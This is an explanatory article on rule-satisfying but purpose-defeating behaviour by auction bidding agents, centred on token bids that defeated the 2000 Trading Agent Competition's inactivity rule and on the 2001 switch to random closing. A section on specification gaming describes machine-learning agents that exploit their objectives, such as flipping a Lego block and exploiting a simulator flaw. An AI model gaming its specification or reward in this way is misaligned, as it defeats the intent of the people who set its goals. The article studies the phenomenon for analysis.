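# Rule-satisfying but purpose-defeating behaviour by automated bidding agents

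## What does it mean to satisfy a rule and defeat its purpose?

Purpose-defeating compliance is behaviour that follows the wording of a rule but prevents the result the rule was meant to produce. People do this with customs law and homework, and automated bidding agents, programs that bid in auctions for a person or firm, do it with rules on when an auction closes. The clearest recorded case comes from the Trading Agent Competition of 2000, a research tournament whose organisers tried to force early bidding. The competing programs responded by placing tiny bids that kept the auctions open until the last minute.

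Two parties have a stake in how such a program behaves: the rule-maker, who writes the market's rules, and the principal, the person or firm for whom the agent bids. An agent can serve its principal very well by complying with a rule in a way the rule-maker never wanted. The rules at issue are mostly procedural, meaning they govern how or when participants must act but don't dictate who gets what.

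### Bidding agents and their auctions

A bidding agent decides when to bid, on what, and how much. *Autonomous Bidding Agents in the Trading Agent Competition* (Greenwald and Stone, 2001) gives an almost trivial program for a single item of known value: bid slightly above the ask price (the price that a new bid must beat) until the auction closes or the price passes the item's value. Bidding gets hard when the value of one good depends on others. A hotel room in a distant city is worthless without a flight, and a room in one hotel removes the need for a room in another on the same night, so an agent that buys whole trips cannot value any one item by itself. *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, 2002) describes the agent's job as a loop that runs until the game is over. For each good, the agent chooses whether to bid now or later, then picks a quantity, then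 a price. Closing rules affect the choice of whether to bid now or later.

Many people have used a simple bidding agent without knowing the term. On eBay, a buyer can enter the highest price they will pay, and according to eBay's *Automatic bidding*, the site then bids in increments on their behalf, just enough to keep them in the lead. This is called proxy bidding. The buyer still decides when to bid, but the software sets the amounts.

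Both eBay and the competition's hotel market used ascending (English) auctions, in which each new bid must beat the current one. Proxy bidding makes the single-item version close to a second-price auction. According to EconPort's *Bids via a Software Bidding Agent*, a page from a teaching handbook on auctions, the bidder with the highest maximum wins and pays one minimum increment above the second-highest maximum. If one buyer's maximum is $50, another's is $40 and the increment is $1, the first buyer pays $41.

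The Trading Agent Competition had 16 identical rooms to sell for each hotel and night, so it used a multi-unit auction in which the 16 highest bids won and every winner paid the lowest winning bid. Stone, Littman and colleagues (2011), whose agent won the 2000 tournament, give an example in *ATTac-2000*. Suppose there are 15 bids at $300 and two at $150. The 15 high bidders and the earlier of the two $150 bidders get rooms, and all 16 pay $150. The ask price that everyone sees during the auction is also $150, the sixteenth-highest bid, so nobody can tell from it that 15 bidders are willing to pay twice as much.

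Because of that hidden demand, one more bid of $300 in the final seconds would raise the sixteenth-highest bid to $300 and double the price for all 16 winners. A bidder who had planned a trip around $150 rooms would find out too late to plan another.

### How auctions end

A hard close ends the auction at a fixed time, whatever the bidding. eBay is the standard example, but Morton, in *Say Goodbye To Sniping?*, reports that in August 2026 eBay expanded a different format to all auctions on its Australian site. Under that format, a bid in the final minute resets the clock to 60 seconds, and the extensions continue until bidding stops. Help pages for other countries still described this as a limited test. In one version of the test, which eBay's *How bidding works* describes for some trading cards, a bid in the last two minutes adds two minutes.

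An auction with those extensions has a soft close, meaning that its end moves later whenever a bid arrives near the scheduled time. A human auctioneer also runs a soft close by waiting to drop the gavel until nobody in the room will bid higher. Amazon's former auction site used one too, and a bid in the last ten minutes kept the auction open for ten minutes from that bid.

An inactivity rule closes an auction early if no new bid arrives for some period. Games in the 2000 competition lasted 15 minutes, but a hotel auction could close long before that if nobody bid for roughly a minute. The organisers did not specify the exact period.

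With random closing, bidders cannot predict when or in what order the auctions will end. In the 2001 competition, the organisers closed one randomly chosen hotel auction after four minutes, another after five, and so on until the eighth and last closed after eleven.

Soft closes and inactivity rules both count the time since the last bid, but they have different purposes. Under a soft close, a bid that prolongs the auction serves the rule's purpose by giving rivals time to respond. An inactivity rule is meant to draw out serious bids through the prospect of an early closing, but any valid bid, however small, delays that closing for another minute. A token bid is one that an agent places at or near the lowest allowed price to satisfy or reset a rule, not mainly to win.

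### Why an auctioneer wants early bids

Late bidding, or sniping, means holding back serious bids until just before the close. It often makes sense for the individual bidder. Wellman and colleagues say bidders wait to avoid committing too soon and to keep useful information from competitors. Committing early was a disadvantage in their tournament because an agent could neither withdraw a hotel bid nor resell a room.

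This becomes a problem when every bidder reasons the same way. A rising price shows bidders how much demand there is, and a travel agent who sees Tuesday's rooms getting expensive can move a client to Wednesday. If nobody bids seriously until the end, the price stays low and then jumps. The auction effectively becomes a sealed-bid auction, in which each bidder names a price without seeing what the others will pay. Greenwald and Stone found that this happened in most of the 2000 hotel auctions and made the final prices unpredictable.

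Each bidder gains from others' early bids but gives something away by bidding early itself. Bidders left to themselves will therefore probably make too few early bids, which gives a rule-maker a reason to intervene. The 2000 competition did so with its inactivity rule. Stone and colleagues describe the rule as a way "to prevent agents from all waiting until the end of the game". The 2002 account, two of whose authors had led the organisation of the tournament, describes it as an attempt to get agents to bid early.

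### Specification gaming

Artificial intelligence researchers use the broader term "specification gaming" for behaviour of this kind. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who gets the right answers by copying another student's homework and learns nothing. In one of their machine learning examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

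The term "specification gaming" comes from a project to collect examples of such behaviour. In April 2018, Krakovna (2018) used the name for a master list in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Similar lists were already circulating, and Krakovna thanked Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, among others, for helping to collect the cases. By 2020 the group had gathered about 60 examples. Krakovna acknowledges that the category is "somewhat vague", and reserves it for behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. Reward hacking is the type of specification gaming in which a trained system exploits flaws in the reward its developers use to train it.

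An auction agent that games a closing rule fits the general idea, but it differs from the Lego case in who wrote the rule. In the Lego case, the people who wrote the objective also built the agent. In an auction, the rule-maker writes the closing rule, while somebody else builds the agent and scores it on how well it buys. An agent that keeps an auction open with token bids defeats the rule-maker's intention, but it may be doing exactly what its designer and its principal want.

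### A test in four parts

"Gaming the rules" is a phrase that people apply to almost any conduct they dislike. Purpose-defeating compliance is narrower, and a case has to meet four conditions:

1. The behaviour meets the wording of the rule.
2. The purpose of the rule is on record.
3. The rule does not achieve that purpose.
4. The agent acts as it does because this is cheaper than what the rule-maker intended.

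A customs dispute shows how the conditions work outside auctions. In 1987 the German firm Emsland-Stärke exported potato and wheat starch to Switzerland and collected the refund that the European Community paid on farm exports. As soon as Swiss customs had released the starch, it went back into the Community unaltered and by the same means of transport, the potato starch to Germany and the wheat starch to Italy. German customs demanded about 320,000 marks back. The European Court of Justice agreed in *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000) that the exports had met all the formal conditions for the refund. The referring German court thought that the objective of the rules had nevertheless not been achieved. The detour was also profitable because, as the European Commission pointed out, the export refund was roughly double the production refund for starch and import duties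 were particularly low.

The case is weakest in its evidence of the refunds' purpose. The judgment quotes no passage in which the drafters state that purpose, so a reader has to infer it, mainly from a clause that makes payment depend on proof of import when the goods might be brought straight back.

With small changes to the facts, the case would no longer meet the test. If the firm had forged the Swiss certificates and left the starch in a German warehouse, it would have broken the rule. If the customs office's software paid twice on any form that arrived at midnight, a firm that filed at midnight would be exploiting a bug, because no wording entitled anybody to the second payment. A starch maker that sells more in Switzerland because Swiss buyers offer a better price is responding to an incentive, and there is no rule for it to satisfy or defeat.

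Krakovna and colleagues would draw the line around bugs differently. Their collection includes a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead exploited a flaw in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They argue that the real problem is the designer's false assumption about how the simulator works, not the bug itself. That seems a sensible way to sort cases in machine learning, where an agent in training has no published rulebook, only the program. But an auction has both a published rule and a server that runs it. An agent that profits from a mismatch between the two has not complied with the published rule, and the remedy is to repair the server, whereas purpose-defeating compliance is possible even when the server works perfectly.

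The distinction between rules and incentives matters just as much, because it means most sniping doesn't count as purpose-defeating compliance. In a passage that EconPort reproduces, eBay has recommended that buyers enter their maximum early and let the proxy system bid for them. This is a recommendation, not a rule, so a buyer who ignores it and bids in the last ten seconds isn't complying with a rule by doing so. Late bidding is purpose-defeating compliance only where a procedural rule is aimed at it and the bidder follows the rule's wording while still holding back serious bids.

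Without a recorded purpose, it is hard to tell a loophole from a clever solution. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which startled human experts and proved pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. They admit that they have no objective way to separate the two kinds of surprise. Outsiders can check the behaviour against a written purpose, which is better evidence if the rule-maker wrote it down before the behaviour appeared.

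However, an agent can also satisfy the wording of a stated purpose without serving it. If the aim is to make agents "bid early", a one-dollar bid in the second minute technically qualifies. The purpose makes sense only together with the reason for it, which in an auction is that early bids should reveal demand. This is less of a concern for the 2000 competition because Wellman and colleagues themselves judged the inactivity rule ineffective.

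The condition about cost takes the place of the legal requirement of intention. The European Court of Justice held that an abuse requires both a failure to achieve the rule's purpose and an intention to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. It left the German court to decide whether Emsland-Stärke had that intention; the firm maintained that it did not know what its buyers planned to do with the starch. A bidding program can't be questioned, and it is not obvious what its intention would be. It is much easier to establish whether a token bid costs less than a serious one, usually from the prices and rules of the auction. Showing that the agent bids as it does *because* of the saving requires more evidence, such as an account from its designers of how it chooses its bids, which several entrants in the 2000 competition published.

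## How did agents defeat the inactivity rule in the 2000 Trading Agent Competition?

Several agents defeated the inactivity rule by repeatedly submitting small bids, some only a dollar above the ask price. They saved their real offers for the last moments of the game.

The final rounds took place in Boston on 8 July 2000, after months of practice games and a qualifying round over the Internet. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan and Peter Wurman of North Carolina State University led the organisers. Wellman and colleagues count 18 participants, as does O'Malley (2001), a programmer on the Michigan team, in *Agents & Automated Online Trading*. Greenwald and Stone, who both competed, count 22. One figure may be for teams and the other for programs, since at least one team registered several agents.

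### A game about travel

In each 15-minute game, eight agents competed against one another. Each acted as a travel agent for eight clients who wanted to go from the imaginary TACtown to Boston and back within the same five days. It had to buy everything in 28 simultaneous auctions: eight for flights, eight for hotel rooms and twelve for entertainment tickets.

The supply of flights was unlimited, and each price started between $250 and $400 and moved by at most $10 every 30 to 40 seconds. Rises and falls were equally likely, so on average an agent lost nothing by waiting. Entertainment tickets mattered less. Each agent started with a few and could trade them with the others, but it could usually do reasonably well by keeping what it had.

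Hotel rooms were the scarce good, with only 32 available each night for 64 clients. The game had two hotels, the Grand Hotel and Le Fleabag Inn, each with 16 rooms on each of four nights. A separate auction sold each hotel's rooms for each night, and all 16 winners paid the sixteenth-highest bid. The agents competed hardest for the two middle nights, especially at the Grand Hotel.

A complete trip was worth $1,000, less $100 for each day by which the arrival or departure missed the client's preferred date. Staying at the Grand Hotel added $50 to $150, depending on the client, and each event added up to $200. A trip missing a flight or a room for any night was worth nothing. An agent's score was the total value of its clients' trips minus what it spent.

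*The First International Trading Agent Competition* (Stone and Greenwald, 2000) breaks down the score from one game played by ATTac-2000, the eventual winner. One client wanted to stay from day 1 to day 3 but went home on day 2 (a penalty of 100), slept at the Grand Hotel (a bonus of 125) and saw a baseball game (a bonus of 113). That trip was worth 1,000 − 100 + 125 + 113 = 1,138, and all eight clients' trips together were worth 9,443. The agent spent $5,364 and earned $75 from selling tickets, so it scored 4,154. A good score was between 3,000 and 4,000.

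A trip was worth nothing unless it was complete, so buying early was risky. An agent that bought flights for days 2 and 4 but then failed to get a room for night 3 had wasted its money on the flights and the room for night 2. The natural response was to watch hotel prices and decide everything late, and Stone and colleagues designed ATTac-2000 to do this. Flights would be no more expensive later, on average, and hotel prices, which could only rise, became a better guide to the final price as the game went on.

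### The inactivity rule

The organisers tried to break this habit by threatening to close any hotel auction that went roughly a minute without a new bid. An auction without such a gap stayed open until the 15 minutes ran out. Wellman and colleagues write that the purpose was "to encourage agents to bid early", and an earlier draft of the article by Stone and Greenwald describes the rule as an attempt to prevent the unpredictable final prices that late bidding caused.

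In theory, the threat of an early close gave agents that needed rooms a reason to bid. If agents waited, an auction might close with only a handful of $1 bids, and the agents that had placed them would get the rooms for almost nothing. But any bid above the ask price restarted the clock, and the ask price was zero at the start of the game, so a very low bid was enough to keep an auction open.

The organisers concluded that the rule "proved ineffective, as agents merely entered minimal increments at measured intervals". This conclusion is credible because both organisers and competitors signed it. Wellman and Wurman had led the team that made the rule. Of their co-authors, Amy Greenwald had helped to build the agent that came second, and Peter Stone the agent that won. The evidence of the rule's purpose is a little weaker than it could be, because the organisers' paper (2002) and the draft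 (2000) were both written after the games.

The organisers also recorded every bid. Working with Wurman, Healey (2001) pictured one game from the final rounds in *Visualizing Market Data*, drawing each bid as a small tower whose position shows the time and the auction, colour the agent, and height the price. In the hotel auctions, some agents periodically placed very low bids to make sure the auctions would "stay alive". The tall towers near the end show agents bidding everything a room was worth to them. Healey remarks that such patterns were not obvious from the activity logs or the market graphs, which makes sense for token bids in particular, because a one-dollar bid hardly moves a price graph. The picture covers only one game and does not include a count of the bids.

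### How ATTac-2000 did it

Designers' descriptions are better evidence of why an agent bid $1 every so often than bid records, which can show only that it did. Stone and colleagues wrote the fullest description. Their agent, ATTac-2000, spent nearly the whole game in what they call passive mode, then switched to active mode at the end.

The program ran in a loop. On each pass it fetched the latest prices and worked out the most profitable set of trips at those prices, and therefore how many rooms of each type it needed. In passive mode it bought no flights. In each hotel auction it aimed to be in line for a certain number of rooms, which depended on the ask price:

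| Ask price | Rooms ATTac-2000 aimed for |
|---|---|
| $0 (only at the very start) | 8 |
| Up to $10 | As many as its current plan needed, but at least 4 |
| Above $10, up to $20 | As many as its current plan needed, but at least 2 |
| Above $20, up to $50 | As many as its current plan needed, but at least 1 |

If the agent's existing bids would already win that many rooms at the current price, it did nothing. Otherwise, it bid for the full number at $1 above the ask price.

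Stone and colleagues were willing to waste $40 to $50 per room type, which is the cost of four rooms at $10, two at $20 or one at $50. Bidding this way kept hotels available that the agent did not currently need, in case prices elsewhere made them attractive. At worst, the agent would have wasted $320 to $400, around a tenth of a good score, but only if all eight hotel auctions closed early and left it with rooms it could not use. The designers chose the figures by hand, without detailed experiments, and suspected that the exact values made little difference.

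ATTac-2000 was instructed to do nothing when it was already in line for the rooms it needed. Its designers were happy for the auction to close then, because the agent would get its rooms cheaply and its rivals would get none later. It bid to keep an auction open only when an early close would have left it short of rooms.

The switch to active mode came as late as the designers dared. ATTac-2000 measured the average time that one pass through its loop took, which ranged from 10 seconds to well over a minute, mostly depending on how busy the server was. If T<sub>b</sub> is that average and T<sub>l</sub> is the time left in the game, it switched when

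T<sub>l</sub> ≤ 2 × T<sub>b</sub>.

If each pass took 20 seconds, for example, serious bidding began 40 seconds before the end of a 900-second game. One pass was enough to place all the bids, and the second was a margin for error.

The designers wanted that margin because of problems in the qualifying round, when an earlier version always switched with 50 seconds left. Sometimes the network and the server were so slow that fetching prices and sending bids took longer than that, and the agent ended the game without flights or, worse, with flights and no rooms. It scored below 1,000 in 12 of its 88 qualifying games, and below zero in seven of those. Stone and colleagues blame these low scores largely on the fixed switching time. The delays persisted into the final rounds, when O'Malley found that one slow database query could hold up a bid for 25 to 35 seconds. Late bidding was therefore risky,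 but most teams kept doing it and worked on their timing.

### What the other agents did

Stone and Greenwald collected descriptions of 12 agents from their builders. UATrader, from the University of Arizona, was the purest token bidder among them. For the first 13 minutes of the hotel auctions, it submitted "dummy bids at fixed time intervals to keep the auctions from closing". It calculated which hotel each client should stay in only when two minutes were left. UATrader played in the qualifying round but did not reach Boston, so the low bids in Healey's picture came from other agents.

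Aster, built at the software company InterTrust Technologies, finished third. It also bid $1 above the ask price for most of the game, but its designers said they did this in the hope of getting cheap rooms if an auction closed early. They kept the bids to the minimum to avoid pushing prices up. They also limited these early bids to two consecutive nights per client, even for clients with longer stays. If one of two nights became expensive, Aster could drop it and still use the other. With three nights and an expensive one in the middle, it might have been stuck with a useless room on either side.

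UmbcTAC, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, came fourth. According to Greenwald and Stone, it bid for hotels continually "to guard against the possibility of hotel auctions closing early". Its early bids weren't always minimal. It bid the current price plus the latest increase, so if a room had gone from $20 to $26, it bid $32. It updated its information every 4 to 6 seconds, while competitors reported delays of 8 to 20 seconds. It left its flight purchases and highest hotel bids to the last few seconds of the game.

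Two lower-placed Swedish agents, RiskPro and T1, opened with low hotel bids. RiskPro bid $1 in both hotels, and T1 bid $5 for eight rooms in every hotel auction. T1 then checked the auctions every 15 seconds and bid $10 above the ask price wherever it was set to win fewer rooms than it needed.

EZAgent is harder to classify, because its behaviour was close to what the organisers intended. Its designer wanted a positive score with as little code as possible. About every ten seconds throughout the game, the program bid $10 above the ask price for any room that a client needed and that it was not already winning. The designer put no pause between rounds of bidding because an auction might close after a spell of inactivity. EZAgent therefore bid early, for rooms its clients were going to use, and raised its bids as competition increased. It reached the semi-finals.

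The inactivity rule did prompt some bids in the early minutes, and EZAgent's were reasonably honest, but most agents made very few. Stone and Greenwald found that most agents avoided bidding on hotels early unless the ask price was very low, or had not changed for a while and an early close looked possible.

People wrote all these strategies. Some agents adjusted numbers, such as ATTac-2000's switching time, as they played, but none of the 12 descriptions includes a program that arrived at token bids by trial and error. The designers learned from practice games, held from February to June, and from a record of every transaction after each game. Stone and colleagues describe an "escalating arms race" as teams adapted to one another. The Arizona team settled on its approach after analysing several games and watching how other agents behaved.

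### Winning cheaply or playing for time

Stone and colleagues give two motives for ATTac-2000's small early bids. The agent might win a room cheaply if the auction closed, or it might stop the auction from closing. A $1 bid looks the same under either motive, and the server restarted the clock in both cases. The motives call for different behaviour only when the agent is already in line to win what it needs. An agent looking for a bargain should then stop bidding and let the auction close, as ATTac-2000 did, while an agent trying to delay the close should keep bidding, which was the purpose of a fixed schedule like UATrader's.

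UATrader's dummy bids were clearly token bids. Aster's probably weren't, because a $1 bid is just a low offer if the designer would be happy to get the room at that price. UmbcTAC's bids are hard to classify because frequent bidding can both prevent an early close and leave the agent holding a winning bid if one happens. Some of ATTac-2000's early bids were for rooms in its current plan, while others were for hotels it had no current use for, partly to keep the choice open.

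The distinction matters for judging the designers, but it made little difference to the organisers' problem. Whatever the reason for it, a $1 bid doesn't show rivals whether the bidder would stop at $5 or go on to $1,000. Bargain-hunters could even keep an auction going unintentionally. Once an auction had 16 low bids, each new one pushed out an old one, which gave the displaced agent a reason to bid another dollar. This is consistent with a price graph that Stone and Greenwald give as typical, in which the ask price rises slowly for most of the game and then sharply at the end. The rule would probably have failed even if nobody had tried to get round it.

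### Why it paid

Keeping an auction open could cost an agent very little, as an example with invented bids shows. Suppose one agent bids for a single room every 45 seconds, always at the lowest whole-dollar price allowed, and nobody else bids until the final minute. The agent makes 19 bids in 900 seconds, the last at 855 seconds. The first 16 can all be at $1, because the ask price is the sixteenth-highest bid and stays at zero until there are 16 bids. The sixteenth raises the ask price to $1, so the last three have to be at $2. The sixteenth-highest bid is still $1, so the ask price is still $1 after more than 14 minutes of steady bidding.

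If no serious bids came, the agent would pay $16 for 16 rooms. If at least 16 serious bids came in the last minute, they would displace all its bids, and it would pay nothing. Bidding this way in all eight hotel auctions would put $128 at risk, against trips worth about $1,000 for each of eight clients. Prices in the actual games rose faster than this because several agents were bidding at once, some in steps of $10. The agents' designers also tended to choose intervals shorter than 45 seconds, which was sensible because the server could delay a bid by half a minute.

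The serious bids that the organisers wanted were much riskier for the agent. Bidding seriously in the third minute would have committed it to a room before it knew what the neighbouring nights would cost, and might have shown competitors some of the demand they were trying to guess.

The cost was lower still for most agents because one bid kept the auction open for all eight. It could close early only if no agent bid. If each agent had independently had just an even chance of bidding in a given minute, there would have been no bids in one minute out of 256. People usually wait for someone else to pay for a shared benefit, but a bid cost only a dollar or so, and a designer who could not be sure that other agents would bid had little reason to save the money.

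Keeping the auctions open was useful mainly because agents knew exactly when bidding would stop. The inactivity rule could end an auction early, but 15 minutes remained the latest closing time, and a bid in the last few seconds before then left rivals no time to respond. Agents kept the auctions open so they could wait until those seconds to bid. After the competition, Greenwald and Stone suggested a soft close like Amazon's, which would have removed this opportunity.

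### The last minutes

The participants called the final stretch of the game the "witching hour". Most agents bought their flights between five minutes and 30 seconds before the end, and the most aggressive hotel bidding came in the last moments. Many of those bids were around $1,000 for a single room.

Such a bid makes sense because the agent has already paid for the flights. In a hypothetical example, a client's one-night trip is worth $1,000 and the agent has spent $600 on flights. Without a room, the agent loses the $600, but if it buys one for $900, it loses only $500 (1,000 − 900 − 600 = −500). It is better off paying anything up to $1,000 for the room, even if the trip as a whole makes a loss.

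The risk was greater for longer stays. ATTac-2000 bid the full value at stake on every room a client needed, so the rooms for one trip could together cost more than the trip was worth. Stone and colleagues considered avoiding this by dividing the value among the nights, but decided against it because one missing room would ruin the whole trip.

In the qualifying round few agents bid this way, and those that did generally beat the rest. They always got their rooms, and they paid far less than they had bid because the sixteenth-highest bid, which set the price, still came from a more cautious agent. Other teams noticed, and by the final rounds most agents were bidding around $1,000. Some auctions drew more than 16 such bids, which pushed the price to around $1,000 as well, and many agents finished games with negative scores.

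It took about three high bidders to make hotels expensive. Each agent had eight clients, so it needed at most eight rooms in a hotel on any night. Two high bidders would together need 16 rooms only if all their clients were staying in the same hotel on the same night, which hardly ever happened. Before each game, ATTac-2000 therefore downloaded the list of participants from the competition's website, compared it with a list of known high bidders, and prepared for expensive hotels if it found three or more. Some people at the competition questioned whether this was ethical.

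Prices did not explode in every game. In the early games of the final rounds they stayed low, to the surprise of Stone and colleagues, and then rose suddenly towards the end of the tournament. Some popular hotels closed at over $400 in the last two games. The finalists' scores over the 13 games of the semi-finals and finals were as follows:

| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
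| ATTac-2000 | 3,398 | 443 |
| RoxyBot | 3,283 | 545 |
| Aster | 3,068 | 493 |
| UmbcTAC | 3,051 | 1,123 |
| ALTA | 2,198 | 1,328 |
| DAIHard | 1,873 | 1,657 |
| RiskPro | 1,570 | 1,607 |
| T1 | 1,167 | 1,593 |

Stone and Greenwald describe the top four agents as statistically tied. The first three stood out for their consistency, and all three had some defence against price spikes. ATTac-2000 used earlier games to forecast closing prices and avoided hotels that looked likely to become expensive. RoxyBot (built by Greenwald and Justin Boyan) and Aster spread their clients over different rooms to avoid depending too much on any one.

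Token bids don't explain the ranking, since ATTac-2000 came first and T1 came last even though both opened with low bids for eight rooms in every hotel auction. This is roughly what one would expect if a token bid keeps the auction open for every agent, giving the bidder no advantage over the others. One therefore can't tell from the scores how much the practice helped.

Stone and colleagues later ran controlled games to test their price forecasts. ATTac-2000 played against seven altered copies of itself. "High-bidders" planned their trips on current prices instead of forecasts. "Low-bidders" did the same, but offered only $50 above the ask price for a room, where the original would have offered the room's full value. Against seven high-bidders, at least one hotel price rose sharply in every game, and ATTac-2000 won by an average of 9,526 points over 14 games. With only two high-bidders,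 its average lead over them fell to 209 points over 282 games, which was not statistically significant. These results are good evidence that forecasting the price spikes helped. They don't show whether keeping the auctions open helped, because the experiment did not vary the closing rule or compare agents with and without token bids.

Neither the organisers nor the entrants reported replaying the game without the inactivity rule, or with a rule that only a substantial bid could restart the clock. The rule may have had a benefit that nobody measured, if it made other designers bid as steadily as EZAgent's did. It is also unclear how much of the chaos at the end came from late bidding itself, and how much from agents that had already bought their flights and would pay almost anything for a hotel room.

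The organisers were willing to ban conduct they thought spoiled the game. T1's team had registered several agents, partly to find out whether the rules favoured collusion, and discovered that every agent had unlimited credit. One agent could earn billions by selling overpriced event tickets to a partner that deliberately lost money, and the organisers eventually banned this. They dealt with the token bids by changing the auction instead, moving to random closing the next year.

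## Did random closing solve the problem in 2001?

Random closing made token bids useless for keeping an auction open and moved serious bidding from the last minute of the game to the fourth minute, but agents still held back until just before the next hotel was due to close.

### The new rule

The second competition ended in Tampa, Florida, on 14 October 2001. The organisers kept the travel game but cut it from 15 minutes to 12 and replaced the inactivity rule. Four minutes into the game, the server closed one of the eight hotel auctions at random, then another each minute until the last closed at eleven minutes. Every auction still open was equally likely to be next.

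A token bid had worked in 2000 because it restarted a clock. In 2001 the auctions closed whether or not anybody was bidding, so the only thing a $1 bid could do was win a room, and that required fewer than 16 better bids.

Waiting until the end no longer worked either. If a client needed three nights in one hotel, there was a three in eight chance that one of those three auctions would be the first to close. By the eleventh minute only one auction was left, so an agent that had saved all its bids for the end could buy rooms in only one hotel for one night. Wellman and colleagues note that agents had to keep active bids in all the open auctions because any of them might close next. Most agents bid only on the rooms in their current plan, while the new version of ATTac bid in every open hotel auction.

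These bids were commitments, because an agent couldn't make a high bid to impress its rivals and then withdraw it. Under the "beat-the-quote" rule described in *Trading Agents Competing* (Wellman, Cheng and colleagues, 2003), an agent changing a hotel bid had to offer at least $1 above the ask price for at least as many rooms as it was already in line to win.

### Waiting for the end of the minute

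The order of closing was random, but the timetable was fixed. Agents didn't know which hotel would close next, but they knew exactly when.

Agents also had no reason to bid early in the minute. In 2000 the server had updated hotel prices continually, but in 2001 it did so only once a minute, when it closed an auction. Agents typically spent most of the minute calculating and bid near the end. Their exact timing depended on the network delay they expected and how cautious they were about missing the close.

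This was late bidding on a small scale. It was mostly harmless because rivals saw a bid's effect at the same moment whether it arrived early or late in the minute.

Random closing did not get most agents to bid in the first few minutes, when published prices could have shown where demand was building up. Vetsikas and Selman (2002), in *WhiteBear*, describe an agent that came third in the 2001 finals. It held back its first serious hotel bids until the fourth minute to avoid raising prices early or giving information away, and they observed that most agents bid just before the four-minute mark. The habit continued in the next year's competition, where Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2011), in *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, found that price quotes contained no useful information until the fourth minute.

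WhiteBear made a few very low bids at the start of the game, whether or not it needed the rooms. They looked like the token bids of 2000, but they could not affect when an auction closed. WhiteBear used them to try to pick up spare rooms cheaply, which would make it easier to change plans later.

By 2006 the game lasted nine minutes, and one hotel auction closed at the end of each of the first eight. The shorter game left less time for waiting at the start, but that year's winner still bid on hotels only moments before the end of a minute, as *RoxyBot-06* (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014) describes.

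### A series of sealed-bid auctions

Agents saw new prices only at the end of each minute, so each minute was in effect a sealed-bid auction that might be the last. In *Generating Bayes-Nash Equilibria to Design Autonomous Trading Agents*, Vetsikas, Jennings and Selman worked out how much an agent should bid in such a round by looking for an equilibrium, a bidding strategy that no bidder would gain by abandoning if all the others followed it.

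Their simplest case has two bidders and one item, and the winner pays its own bid. Each bidder's value u for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If there is only one round, each should bid half its value. If the auction closes after this round with probability p and otherwise goes to a second and final round, the equilibrium bid g(u) starts at g(0) = 0 and satisfies

g′(u) = (u − g(u)) / (u × [1 + ((1 − p)/p) × g(u)]).

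When p is 1, the solution is g(u) = u/2, as before. When p is smaller, the term in square brackets is larger and the bid rises more slowly with the bidder's value. A bidder should therefore offer less in the first round when a second round is more likely.

For the competition, they treated the 64 clients as separate bidders for 16 rooms, with each winner paying the sixteenth-highest bid. With evenly spread values, bidders almost stopped holding back, offering at least 94% of their value in the first round and nearly 100% in the last. But with room values collected from actual games, which change during play, the best early bids were close to the current price, and only the late ones came close to the room's full value.

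They eventually used roughly a weighted average of these two extremes, with the weight on the high bid equal to the chance that the auction closes this minute. Suppose a room's current price is $50 and it is worth $450 to the agent. With eight auctions open, the agent bids about $100 (one eighth of 450 plus seven eighths of 50). With four open it bids $150, and when only one is left it bids the full $450. WhiteBear mainly used this strategy in 2005 and came second in the final, half a percent behind the winner.

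Random closing forced agents to make real bids early, but not to bid the full amount a room was worth to them. Experiments with Walverine, the University of Michigan's agent in 2002, suggest that this underbidding only slightly reduced the total value the market achieved. The buyers gained from it, but mostly at the seller's expense. When all eight agents were copies that bid below their true values, they averaged 3,339 points and the market achieved 88.5% of the greatest possible total value, compared with 3,155 points and 89.4% when all eight bid their true values.

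### Why agents bought flights earlier

The agents in 2000 also bought their flights late, but they weren't gaming a rule, because no rule was meant to make them buy early. Waiting cost them nothing on average.

In 2001 the organisers made waiting expensive. Roughly every half minute, the server changed the price of each flight by a random amount between −$10 and x(t). In 2000, x(t) had always been $10. Wellman and colleagues give the new formula as

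x(t) = 10 + (x<sub>a</sub> − 10) × (t/720),

where t is the number of seconds since the start of the game. The server drew x<sub>a</sub> at random between 10 and 90 for each flight and kept it hidden from the agents.

The average change is (x(t) − 10)/2. For a flight with x<sub>a</sub> = 50, the middle of the range, this is zero at the start, about $7 after four minutes and $20 at the end. If the price changes every 30 seconds, an agent that waits four minutes can expect to pay about $30 more than at the start, and one that waits until the end about $250 more. (This ignores the price ceiling of $800.)

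Agents responded by buying much earlier. In 2000, most bought their flights in the last five minutes of the game. Among the 2001 finalists, Urlaub01 bought its flights after 46 seconds on average, livingagents and CaiserSose after about a minute, and ATTac after about two minutes. TacsMan was the slowest, at a little over four minutes.

Delaying some purchases was still worth the extra cost. WhiteBear bought about half its tickets at the start and most of the rest after the first hotel had closed, when it could better predict which nights would be affordable. It also used observed price changes to estimate x<sub>a</sub>, so that it could first buy the flights whose prices were rising fastest. Waiting cost it an extra $240 to $300 per game without these estimates, and not much more than half that with them.

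### Forecasting hotel prices

Under the new rule, agents saw meaningful hotel prices from the fourth minute on, and after each closing they could change their plans for the hotels still open. They also had to commit to flights earlier, often before any hotel had closed, which made a good forecast more valuable. Wellman and colleagues call price prediction a central element of trading strategy that year.

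The organisers entered a copy of ATTac-2000, the previous year's winner, in the 2001 seeding round for comparison. They changed one line of its code so that it placed all its bids before the first hotel closed instead of in the last minute of the game. It averaged 2,412 points over 312 games and came 13th of 19, while the top agent, SouthamptonTAC, averaged 3,164.

It is hard to say how much of this fall was due to the new rules, because the competition had also improved. The organisers entered an unchanged "dummy" agent in both preliminary rounds, and its standing fell substantially as other teams worked on their programs. ATTac-2000 had also been designed to decide everything late, and a one-line change made it decide early without giving it a new method for doing so.

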